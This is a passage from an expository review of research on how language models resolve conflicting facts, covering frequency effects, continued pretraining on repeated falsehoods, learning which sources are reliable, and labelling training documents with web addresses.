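Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, found much stronger competition between facts in an experiment where they controlled the training text. They use *knowledge overshadowing* to mean that a model ignores the words that distinguish a rare fact from a similar, more common one, and gives the common fact's answer. In one of their training sets, five statements about different events each ended with the location "Dubai", and one statement about a toy company's move ended with "Istanbul". When asked about the toy company, the model tended to answer "Dubai".

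To measure this, they divided the rate at which a model gives the common answer to the rare question by the rate at which it gives the common answer to the questions it belongs to. If a model answered "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai events and 45% of the Istanbul events (invented numbers), the result, R, would be 0.5. They trained models from scratch on random strings of tokens, with the common pattern between 2 and 100 times as frequent as the rare one, and found that

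R = α log(P / P₀),

where P is the ratio of common to rare statements and α and P₀ are constants that they fitted to the results. Because of the logarithm, going from 2:1 to 10:1 raises R by as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. R also rose with the logarithm of the model's size, and with the length of the whole question relative to the words that set the rare fact apart. When Zhang and colleagues used these formulas to predict errors in models that they had fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, the predictions were off by 8% on average.

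The researchers saw similar mistakes in finished chatbots. A Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning. They couldn't count the relevant statements in Qwen's training data, so this example is only an illustration.

In these experiments both facts are true but answer different questions, so the model's mistake is to mix them up rather than to choose the wrong side of a dispute. Outdated claims could cause the same kind of mistake, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. A question about the current advice on peanuts may differ from one about the old advice by a single word, and a model that overlooked "current", as Qwen overlooked "African", would give whichever advice was more common.

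They found that overshadowing gets worse in larger models, whereas larger models more often gave both answers in ElephantBench. Both findings could be true because ElephantBench counts answers that a model leaves out, while R counts answers that belong to a different question. A larger model could remember more rare facts and still mix them up when a question is mostly about something common.

### Where rival versions sit in a model

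A model that gives the common version may have lost the rare one or may still have both. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) investigated this in *Where Knowledge Collides*, using short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two versions of their biography, which differed only in the person's university or employer. They trained four models, with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, on all of the biographies, and a second copy of each model on a set with only one version per person.

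A model processes text through a stack of *layers*, each of which adjusts the numbers it receives from the layer before. Researchers can decode these numbers partway through to see which word the model would choose if it stopped there. In GPT-2 XL, one of the four models, both copies' confidence in an answer rose steadily until about layer 40 of 48. After that, confidence kept rising in the copy that had read one version but fell in the copy that had read both, as some of its probability moved to competing answers. In the other three models, the conflict also appeared only in the last few layers.

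Pham and colleagues also made models switch versions. They found the 30 *attention heads* (parts of a layer that carry information from one word to another) that contributed most to the version the model hadn't given, and multiplied their output by five. This changed the answer in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, so a version that a model doesn't give can still be in its weights. The same method worked in 48% to 78% of cases for a set of real facts that had changed or were in dispute.

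They found no single mechanism that settles such conflicts. Their results suggest that different attention heads retrieve each version and that the model outputs the version with the stronger signal, but their search was fairly coarse and covered only attention heads. Nothing in the biographies made one university more credible than the other, so the experiment doesn't show whether better evidence would strengthen a version's signal.

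### Repeating a falsehood to a trained model

*Continued pretraining* means training a finished model on new text, still by predicting the next word. Developers do this to keep models up to date. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) used it in *Layer of Truth* to test whether repeating a false claim can replace a fact that a model already knows. They chose 52 well-established facts and paired each with a plausible false alternative, such as Marseille instead of Paris as the capital of France. They then wrote many passages stating the true or false version, in the styles of news stories, encyclopedias, forums, social media and academic papers. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on these passages for 12,000 steps, varying the share that was false.

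| Share of passages with the false version | Share of answers with the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

Another 25% to 35% of answers typically matched neither version. Among the rest, the false version made up roughly a tenth when it was in 10% of the passages, between a third and a half when it was in 50%, and around three-quarters or more when it was in 90% or all of them. These shares are fairly close to the split in the new text, as we would expect from the training loss. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in very small models, which preferred a consistent false rule in 53% of comparisons when it made up half of the examples and in 90% when it made up four-fifths.

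The Qwen models had presumably read that Paris is the capital of France far more often in their original training than they read about Marseille in the new text, and the true version was probably still the more frequent one overall for most of these facts. The recent text influenced them more, at least when it was this concentrated. Recent training text could also help with corrections, if developers repeat them in it often enough.

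The models' answers about individual facts tended to flip suddenly after long stretches with no change. When the models trained only on false passages, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. For a while they could defend their new answers, for example by explaining that helium has four protons. After more training they kept the false answers, but their explanations broke down into loops and fragments. When Churina and colleagues asked about the same facts in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before, but gave unclear answers more often than false ones. As in the biography experiment, the changes were concentrated in the later layers. Putting back numbers from the original model at a single layer restored the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases.

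The new training text consisted entirely of passages about these facts, whereas real misinformation would make up a far smaller part of what a developer adds to a model. The training also sharply lowered the models' scores on a test of common sense, so some of the false answers may have come from general damage to the models. Larger models might respond differently. But the experiment shows that repetition can override a very well-known fact without any new evidence against it.

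### Why recall of true facts isn't enough

We can't conclude from the recall studies that models follow frequency and ignore evidence. Suppose that one model gives whichever answer it has read most often, and that another gives whichever answer has the best evidence among those it has read. Both will answer "Paris" if asked for the capital of France. If asked where a minor poet was born, both may fail if the answer was in only three of the documents they read, because neither has learned it. Both would score better on common facts than on rare ones, and both would get worse if someone deleted the relevant documents and trained them again, so Kandpal and colleagues would have got much the same results from either.

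The two models would give different answers only where the better-supported version is the rarer one and the model has learned both. The peanut advice was in that position for some time after the 2015 trial, when a few new guidelines were outnumbered by many years of old pages. ElephantBench has rarer versions, but it doesn't rank them by evidence. Churina and colleagues used false versions that outnumbered true ones, but their passages included no sources, dates or corrections, so even a model that could use such information would have had little to go on except its earlier training. A fair test has to include some sign of the better evidence in the text and make the better-supported version rarer than its rival, or at least no more common.

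## When true and false versions are equally common, which does training favour?

One way to separate the effect of truth from that of frequency is to make the true and false versions of a claim equally common and see whether a model still favours one. Konstantin Krestnikov did this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using small models he trained from scratch on mathematics problems.

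A program wrote 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once solved correctly and once wrongly. In one version of the text, the errors were random and varied from problem to problem. In another, all the errors for a type of problem came from one false rule. For example, the rule that a × b equals a × (b − 1) gives 40 for 10 × 5. The models had between 3.5 and 86 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The measurement requires a list of every wrong solution that the error generator could have written, and in mathematics a program can produce that list.

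### Why a model can win every comparison without preferring the truth

The usual test compares the probabilities a model assigns to a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem. The *pair accuracy* is the share of problems on which the correct solution gets the higher probability, and 50% is consistent with chance.

But an error can often take several forms. Suppose a problem can go wrong in N ways, and a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct solution and, because it can't predict which error will occur, 0.5/N to each wrong one. If N is 4, each wrong solution gets 0.125, so the correct one is four times as probable as any of them and ranks higher in every pair. The model's pair accuracy is therefore 100%, even though the wrong solutions together are as probable as the correct one. Krestnikov calls this *mass splitting*, where "mass" means probability.

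His alternative is the *aggregate share*, which compares the correct solution with all the wrong ones together:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false₁) + … + P(false_N)].

In the example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 0.5. A model that had memorised which error went with the problem would give 0.5 to that error and nothing to the other three, so the result would also be 0.5. The measure's *null*, its value when a model only matches frequencies, is therefore 50% however many forms the error can take.

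### Random errors and consistent ones

With four models of each size, the average results were:

| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share for the correct solution | Consistent false rule: share for the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

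Every model strongly preferred the correct solution to random errors when measured by pair accuracy, but only the largest preferred it by aggregate share, and only modestly. The largest model's share was nearly the same, at 59.4%, on a separate set of problems made by a different generator.

The measure is biased against the correct solution in small models, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. When Krestnikov trained models on related arithmetic problems with no errors, the correct solution should have had nearly 100% of the probability. It had 99.7% in the largest model but only 64.1% in the smallest, where the rest went to wrong solutions that weren't in the training data. The safest reading of the small models' results is that these models show no preference for the correct solution.

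No model favoured the correct solutions over those produced by the consistent false rule. The shares were slightly below 50%, but the false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get more probability. Among problems whose two solutions had the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Mass splitting can't affect this result, because a single rule gives only one wrong solution per problem.

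Mass splitting is a flaw in the test, but it also affects what users see. If a system always gives the most probable answer, a correct answer with a probability of 0.5 beats four wrong ones with 0.125 each. Random errors then do little damage, just as the correct answer usually gets the most support when independent sources make different mistakes. A consistent error does more damage because all its probability falls on one wrong answer. When the largest models wrote out their own solutions, those trained with random errors solved 70.4% of the factoring problems, and those trained with the false rule solved 38.3%. For differentiation, the figures were 79.5% and 56.5%.

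When random errors outnumbered the correct solution, the largest models still favoured it more than its frequency would suggest. With four different errors for each correct solution, the correct one made up 20% of the solutions, but the models gave it a share of 36.1%, or 31.4% when all the solutions had the same length. By contrast, the models' preference for a consistent false rule rose with its frequency, as the previous section described.

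There is a loose parallel in reinforcement learning, where an automatic checker rewards a model for answers that pass. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found that moderate random mistakes by the checker only slowed learning, while a checker that consistently accepted certain wrong answers could stop progress early or destroy the model's performance.

### Explanations that Krestnikov withdrew

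In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov explained the difference by compression. Training a model to predict text is mathematically close to compressing that text, and a rule that applies everywhere takes little space, whether it is true or false. The model has to memorise random errors one at a time. If this is why models favour the correct solution, a false system that takes more space to describe should do worse.

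He tested this by giving the smallest models several false rules for each type of problem and choosing among them at random. The results looked like strong support until he measured the aggregate share:

| False rules per type of problem | Pair accuracy | Share for the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

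Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy by 32 points but did not change the share, because the second rule only split the probability of the wrong solutions. Some of the later fall in the share probably comes from adding up more wrong solutions, so it isn't good evidence that extra rules made the models prefer errors.

A second experiment used a single false rule of adjustable complexity. The rule multiplied a by b, then added a number from a table with L entries, chosen by the remainder of a divided by L. A larger table made the rule longer to describe. In the largest models, the correct solution's share relative to the one wrong solution in the training text rose from 55.6% with one entry to 71.8% with 64. Its share fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when the comparison included every wrong solution the table could have produced. Models that hadn't fully learned the table had spread their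 probability over its entries, which looked like a preference for the truth in the first comparison.

Krestnikov now treats compression as the idea behind the experiments, not something they have established. He once attributed the shares just below 50% for consistent rules to the false rules' simpler text, but he has withdrawn that explanation and now attributes them to length.

One result doesn't fit the general pattern. A table with a single entry is a consistent false rule, yet the correct solution had a share of 55.6% against it in the largest models and 62.6% in the smallest, with solutions of almost equal length. This may be partly because the rule altered only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation. So training can favour the correct solution even when the false rule is consistent, and we don't know which of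 a rule's properties determine whether it does.

A later experiment with larger models, of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, avoided the problem of changing the number of possible errors. Each problem had about 17 or 18 possible wrong solutions, and the training text contained one of them. The experiment varied how that one was chosen. When the choice followed a pattern that the models could learn, the correct solution's share of the probability fell from about 55% to about 43%. The correct solution was still more probable than the wrong one in the text, as it would be if, for example, the wrong one had 40% and all the others together had 17%. The texts also differed in other ways, and Krestnikov could not find out why the share fell below 50%. Still, this is better evidence than the withdrawn experiments that an error does more harm when a model can predict it.

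### Adding evidence against the false rule

These problems contained no evidence for either solution, apart from the mathematics itself. In the paper's first version, Krestnikov also tried adding evidence against the false rule. For instance, the rule would predict 40 items, and the text would report that somebody had counted 50. In one set of texts, each failure came with its own excuse, such as that 5 is prime and therefore needs an extra step. In another, the same correction fixed every failure. On plain problems with no counting, the trained models preferred the correct solution in 48.2% and 49.7% of pairs, which is no better than chance. Repeated reports of the false rule's wrong predictions did not make the models favour the true rule elsewhere. These were the smallest models, though, and the reports might have that effect on a larger one.

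Putting a check inside each problem worked better. After solving an equation, for example, the text substituted the answer back in. A correct solution passed the check exactly, while a false one left a remainder that varied from problem to problem. In the smallest models, pair accuracy was 70.9% with the check and 44.3% on the same problems without it. In the largest models, it was 60.5% with the check. Mass splitting might account for some of the gain, because a model that can't predict the remainder will spread its probability over many possible values. Krestnikov did not measure the aggregate share here.

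### From mathematics to ordinary text

Krestnikov repeated the comparison with 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In the consistent version, the same replacement applied everywhere, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. With random replacements they preferred it in about 70%, but there were far too many possible replacements to calculate a useful share, so we can't conclude much from that figure. We should expect the result for consistent replacements if the altered encyclopedia is as orderly as the real one and nothing else in the training text contradicts it.

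When two versions are equally common, training can favour one because of its style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on two conflicting biographies of each of 1,000 invented people, with five texts for each version. The model gave more probability to the version in newspaper style in 63.9% of comparisons with novels and 60.7% of comparisons with social media. It favoured correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5% of comparisons. Each fact had only one competing version, so mass splitting doesn't explain these preferences. Preferring newspapers to novels may often help, but it wouldn't have helped much with the old advice on peanuts, which appeared in newspapers and official reports too.

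### What is true and what sounds true

A model could also favour claims that sound plausible, which are often but not always true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in much larger models. Each model was given a list of claims labelled true or false, followed by a new claim to label. The listed claims were meant to be obviously true or false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or that the Renaissance began in Japan. The new claim was either a surprising truth, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, or a common misconception, such as that frogs are reptiles. Both "label what is true" and "label what sounds true" fit the list, but they give different labels for the new claim.

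Wen and colleagues tested 287 surprising truths, each preceded by eight examples, and 277 misconceptions, each preceded by 100 examples. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the answers "True" and "False", which avoids problems with badly formatted answers. They did this at many points in the pretraining of two open model families, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion).

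The models switched back and forth between plausibility and truth from one checkpoint to another, even after training on trillions of tokens, rather than moving steadily towards truth. The paper's most dramatic swing was in a different test, in which the answers to the example sums happened to go up by one each time. The larger OLMo3 model went from 81% correct to 0% and back to 81.7% within about 40 billion tokens of training. Larger models generally followed such superficial patterns less often, but they still had sudden lapses.

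The swings don't seem to be noise. Scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable over the same training, the swings also appeared in the underlying probabilities, and a single further training step changed almost nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial ways of answering compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text affects which one the model uses. They could steady the results of the test with rising sums by choosing the model's next training text, which fits this idea, but they did not try this with the test of truth.

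A model that gives a wrong label may still have learned the fact, such as the one about Mercury, but followed the wrong pattern in the examples. The paper prints only the first two examples of each sample prompt. Both are false when the statement to be labelled is a surprising truth, and true when it is a misconception. If the rest were similar, some models may have repeated the earlier label. Even so, the switching makes it hard to argue that more pretraining reliably teaches a model to prefer truth to plausibility. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a very small model that learned to represent whether statements were true and used this to predict later text. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that a model with this ability may not always use it.

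### Outdated theories

Outdated scientific theories look more like Krestnikov's consistent rule than like his random errors. Most pages that repeated the old peanut advice, for example, gave the same age, three. A theory that many people once believed also tends to imply consistent answers to related questions. If real training works as these experiments do, competition among errors will do little to weaken such a theory, and a model will need some other basis for rejecting it.

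But nobody has tested this by training models on equal amounts of text from two real scientific theories, one of them superseded. In the nearest experiment, reported in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on astronomy from before Copernicus. When asked to continue sentences in an old-fashioned style, the original model put the Earth at the centre 8.2% of the time and the fine-tuned model 15.9%. Most of the increase came from the fine-tuned model using premodern concepts such as celestial spheres more often, in 65.4% of its answers instead of about a third. Among those answers, the share that clearly put the Earth at the centre stayed at about 24%. So the model had mainly learned to write like an old astronomer rather than to prefer the old theory. All the new text was on one side, so the experiment can't show which theory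 training would favour if both were equally common.

Real science also has far more internal checks than Krestnikov's problems. An incorrect law of motion would contradict results in engineering, astronomy and many other subjects, and text about those subjects could count against it. It is unknown whether this is enough to make a large model favour the better theory. Advice about when to feed a baby peanuts is connected to fewer other subjects, so it may be closer to Krestnikov's problems.

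People who build scientific datasets face a similar problem. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) notes that an incorrect value can become the local majority by spreading through a chain of citations, and can't then be distinguished from the truth by statistics alone. It proposes checking the value against physics or tracing its source. A language model can use the second remedy only if its training text identifies sources and it learns which to trust.

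## Can models learn in training which sources are reliable?

In small experiments, models can learn, at least to some extent, how reliable a source is, meaning how often its claims turn out to be true. They can't check claims against the world during training, so they can only learn how well a source's claims fit the rest of their training text. This fit is a good guide to reliability when the rest of the text is mostly right, but not when most of it repeats a superseded claim.

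### Learning from random tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, invented their sources so that the model couldn't know anything about them beforehand. They chose 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with random aliases such as "xyz". Some of the training documents were definitions, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", which means that xyz is Cleopatra. The first word, "qwerty", is a random tag that stands for the source. Other documents were questions and answers about an alias, such as one saying that xyz was a queen.

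Training had two stages. In the first, one tag marked only true definitions and another marked only false ones. For example, if a definition with the second tag identified the alias abc as Socrates, the answers about abc in the training data fitted someone else. In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases, with no questions about them. These definitions were all true, whatever their tag, so the model's answers afterwards showed how much it had learned from definitions with each tag.

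| Stage | People | Definitions in the training text | Questions in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | True, with the reliable tag | Yes |
| First | 1,000 | False, with the unreliable tag | Yes |
| First | 400 | None | Yes |
| First | 400 | None (real names, no aliases) | Yes |
| Second | 320 | True, with the reliable tag | No |
| Second | 320 | True, with the unreliable tag | No |
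| Second | 320 | True, with a new tag | No |
| Neither | 240 | None | No |

The main model was a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model. After the second stage, it answered questions about people better when their definitions had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as small but significant, and it held up over 20 repetitions with fresh tags and aliases. The difference was larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias.

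The second stage did not reward this difference, as it had no questions to get right. The model memorised both kinds of definition and learned to predict their wording equally well, but it made more use of one kind. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second without any special training method.

They also tried tags that were only partly reliable. When both tags came with true definitions half the time, the model treated them alike. When the good tag's definitions were true for 95% of the people and the bad tag's were false for 95%, the model absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad one, even though the training text also contained answers that contradicted the false definitions. A model can therefore absorb a source's mistakes if that source is usually right.

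The effect first became noticeable in a model with 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones, probably because larger models have learned more of the facts that show whether a definition fits. It also appeared in three other language models, in an image classifier and, weakly, in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles. The effect generally appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition.

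It is harder to explain why the model, when asked for the name behind an alias, did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The first stage may have mainly taught it to discount the unreliable source, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag.

### Why a tag might change what a model learns

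The *gradient* of a training example describes how the model's weights would have to change for the model to predict that example better. If two examples have gradients that point in similar directions, learning one also helps with the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this for each definition and the questions about the same person:

alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ cos(gradient of definition i, gradient of question j about person i),

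where n is the number of people, k is the number of questions about each, and the cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They used people from the second stage but measured the gradients before the model had read anything about them. Definitions with the reliable tag were already better aligned with their questions, so training on them would improve the answers more.

This may happen because models usually update their weights after each small batch of examples. Earlier mathematical work suggests that small batches favour weights for which different batches have similar gradients. In the first stage, aligning true definitions with their questions does less harm to the model's predictions than aligning false ones, so the true ones would end up better aligned. If this is right, larger batches should weaken the effect. They did, and the effect almost disappeared when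 a batch contained nearly all of the training text. But the model also got worse at every kind of question, so this is fairly weak evidence for the explanation.

The model might instead store definitions from the two sources separately and learn to retrieve only the useful ones. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations as it answered questions. The classifier couldn't tell which tag had come with an alias's definition, which suggests that the model doesn't look up the source when it answers. That could make corrections harder, because a model that keeps no link between a fact and its source can't easily discount the fact if the source later turns out to be unreliable. This inference rests on one negative result, though, and the classifier did succeed when the alias came before the tag.

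### Two invented news sources

An earlier experiment by Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, gives clearer numbers. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unsourced descriptions that agreed with one of the two sources. Each source's reliability was the share of these that matched its own description. They then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

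| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

When TechNews was right three times in four, the model gave TechNews's version 92% of the time. This is close to the best strategy, which is to always choose the more reliable source if nothing else is known. When the sources were equally reliable, the model still favored TechNews slightly, perhaps because the name suggests a better source on chatbots. The figures are averages over five training runs.

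The model only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked it instead to behave in the way the more reliable source described, for instance by replying in German, the early results were inconclusive. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both this experiment and the one with random tags as cases where the model infers the hypothesis about a source's reliability that best explains its training text.

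### Agreement with the majority

Both experiments defined a reliable source as one that agreed with other training text. Li and colleagues varied the amount of agreement. They invented two groups of newspapers that gave conflicting biographies of the same invented people. For some of these people, the fine-tuning text also included biographies with no source, which supported one group or the other. For the rest, it included only the two conflicting versions.

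When the unsourced biographies were split five to five, the model showed almost no preference between the groups. When more of them supported one group, the model also favoured that group's account of people for whom there was no other evidence. This preference grew with the size of the majority and took about ten passes through the text to develop fully.

The model could learn subtler cues too. In another version, all the biographies came from "Global News", but only those with volume numbers on one side of 1,000 agreed with the majority. The model learned to prefer that range, whether it was the lower or the higher one. So in principle, a model could learn that a journal's later guidelines are better than its earlier ones, as long as enough other text agrees with the later ones.

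Li and colleagues used the same method to remove the preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when the unsourced text supported both styles equally, and reversed when nine out of ten unsourced biographies supported the novels. So the preference can change, and agreement with other text plausibly explains where it came from. Because of the cost, they did not pretrain a model to confirm this.

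A model that learns reliability this way can mistake copies of a claim for independent support. The nine biographies that supported one version were rewordings of a single claim, with no sign that anyone had checked it nine times. Repetition made the claim more common and also made the newspapers that printed it look more reliable on other subjects. The truth-discovery programs described earlier have the same problem when they don't allow for copying. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way.

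How much issuing corrections hurts a source's apparent reliability depends on what else it publishes. Suppose a health agency makes 100 claims, of which 98 match most other text and two are new corrections that contradict it. The agency would still look highly reliable, so a model might give its corrections extra weight. A website that publishes only corrections would disagree with most other text on almost every claim, and would look like one of the least reliable sources on the web.

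### Truthful personas

Real web pages seldom come with a tag, so a model has to infer the kind of source from the text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models do this by grouping sources. Truthful sources may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and the paper calls a group of such sources a truthful *persona*. A model that recognises the persona could continue a source's text truthfully even on a subject that the source never discussed in the training data.

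They tested the second half of this idea with arithmetic. Each operation in their training text had a true meaning and a false one. For example, an operation on 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning, addition, and 1 when a source treated it as subtraction. Every equation began with a label for its source. The models were very small, with four layers, and learned from these equations alone.

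In one version of the text, sources A and B were usually right about all four operations and C was usually wrong about all of them. In the other, A, B and C were each right about only two operations, with little overlap, so there was no generally truthful group. Both versions had four more sources, D to G, whose equations covered only three of the operations. G was usually right about those three and D was usually wrong. Joshi and colleagues then checked what the model predicted for these sources on the fourth operation.

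When the training text included a truthful group, the model predicted true answers for G and false ones for D. Without that group, it showed no clear pattern and even tended to predict false answers for G, because the source most like G in the training text was wrong about the fourth operation. Both versions of the text contained true answers for every operation, but the model could extend a source's truthfulness to a new subject only if other sources had been truthful across subjects.

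A further test suggests that the model computed both answers before outputting one. A simple classifier could recover the true answer from the model's internal activations at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of source the equation came from. If larger models do the same, fine-tuning could make them more truthful by changing which answer they output, without teaching them new facts.

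The evidence from an ordinary language model is more mixed. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned the model Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions, and people then judged its answers to 164 other questions. The share of truthful answers rose from 32% to 58%, while training on false answers instead lowered it to 7%. Training on ordinary trivia did not help, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the rise. But many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often right, and the model may have learned to give that answer more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error, though training on false answers still reduced it to 31%.

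Joshi and colleagues could also use Alpaca's internal activations to predict, before it answered, whether its answer would be truthful. Their accuracy was up to about 70%, compared with roughly 60% for always guessing "untruthful". They acknowledge that the features behind a persona might be superficial and merely correlate with truth.

Even if a persona tracks truth in general, it could fail on superseded claims. A model that learned to write like a careful medical authority could learn the old peanut advice from the same text.

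### How would a polished retracted paper fare?

A retracted paper usually looks much like a sound one, with the same formal style, careful spelling and journal name. In Li and colleagues' comparisons, the model favoured scientific reports over novels 61.8% of the time and over social media 59.1%. It showed no preference between scientific reports and newspapers, so style wouldn't help it choose between a retracted paper and a news story about the retraction.

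This preference for formal text was about as strong when the test sentences were written like a novel, so it didn't come only from matching the test's style. It grew with model size in the Pythia family, so larger models may give more weight to a well-written falsehood. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model favoured newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time, compared with 57% to 61% for three models of similar size from other developers. The preference for good spelling was less consistent, at 74.5% for birth dates but 48.1%, or no preference, for what somebody had studied.

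Spelling and style may help a model tell a medical journal from an angry forum post, but they can't distinguish two papers in the same journal when one of them used invented data. The journal's track record doesn't help either, because both papers share it. Agreement with other text may even favour the paper with invented data, if many later papers cite its result and only a short notice retracts it.

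This is a prediction, because none of these experiments included a retracted paper. The result with the 95% reliable tag supports it, since the model favored false statements from a reliable source over true statements from an unreliable one. To do better, a model needs information about the individual paper. Whether a warning inside a training document can supply that information is a separate question.

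### Putting web addresses in front of documents

Developers could make sources easier to learn about by labelling them. Most training collections record each page's web address, a form of *metadata* (information about a document kept apart from its text), but pretraining usually leaves it out. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. The model could use the name to predict the text but did not have to predict the name itself. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them. They call the method MeCo, for metadata conditioning then cooldown.

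After training this way on 160 billion tokens, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% across ten standard tests. With ordinary training, the same model averaged 55.7% after the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7%. The last phase, which leaves out the names, was essential, because a model trained with names before every document until the end scored only 50.3% when tested without them.

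These tests mostly measure general knowledge and reasoning, so they provide little evidence about how models choose between conflicting sources. MeCo raised the TruthfulQA score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary training with more data or better-selected data gave 37.8%. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once.

Gao and colleagues then replaced each website's name with a random string, and the average score was again 56.7%, so the benefit evidently didn't depend on the meaning of names like "wikipedia". They conclude that the names help mainly by grouping documents. Short topic labels written by another model for each document, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well, at 56.6%, even though a topic label gives little information about quality.

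This doesn't quite rule out that the model learned which sources were good. The tags in the experiments on implicit meta-learning were also random strings, and the model still learned which of them to discount. A model could do the same with a scrambled web address after reading enough pages from one site. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give priority to useful sources, or may just organise what it reads better without learning how good each group is. Their results are consistent with both explanations. They also cite an earlier finding by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that putting a special token before invented biographies helped a model memorise them when they were mixed with unrelated text.

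Adding a web address to a question can change a model's answers. On a test of common sense, with no examples in the prompt, the MeCo model scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The trivia address may have raised the score because pages on a trivia site look more like test questions, rather than because they are more truthful.

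Source labels could help with outdated advice, but only partly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 pages discuss peanuts and infants. Twenty are from health agencies, of which 16 give the new advice, and 80 are from parenting forums, of which 8 do. The training loss is lowest if the model gives the new advice 80% of the time after an agency's web address and 10% of the time after a forum's. With no address, it is lowest at 24%, the share in the whole collection. Labels could therefore make it easier for users to get the agencies' answer by asking for it. But the last phase of MeCo has no labels, so the loss is again lowest at the overall share, and most users don't put a web address before their questions.

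### Quality labels and larger models

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found that labelling training documents with their full web addresses sped up learning, but labelling them by topic or with a direct quality score did not. They tested models with 1.5 billion parameters and mixed in some unlabelled documents throughout training. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% on nine tests, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training and 46.6% for the quality score. Without examples, addresses made almost no difference. Adding the quality score to the address removed the benefit. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the gain from MeCo's two phases, possibly because they used different data and a different test procedure.

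The quality score may have been too coarse, since it had only three values in this collection. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a version of the score at least ten times finer, and the average rose to 47.3%. Full addresses were still slightly better, at 47.7%. The website's name alone gave 47.2%, and the rest of the address, which often describes the topic, gave 46.9%, so the benefit of an address doesn't come only from identifying the source. Giving the model both the address and the finer score had no additional benefit by the end of training.

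They also found that a classifier judged a document's quality more accurately from a model's internal activations if the model had trained with addresses. This is some evidence that source labels help a model represent quality. But "quality" here means how educational another language model judged a page to be, so a clearly written textbook chapter with the old peanut advice would score well.

Training with labels can also do harm when a model later has little context, such as a short question from a user. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that it can make a model worse at inferring what kind of text it is dealing with from limited context.

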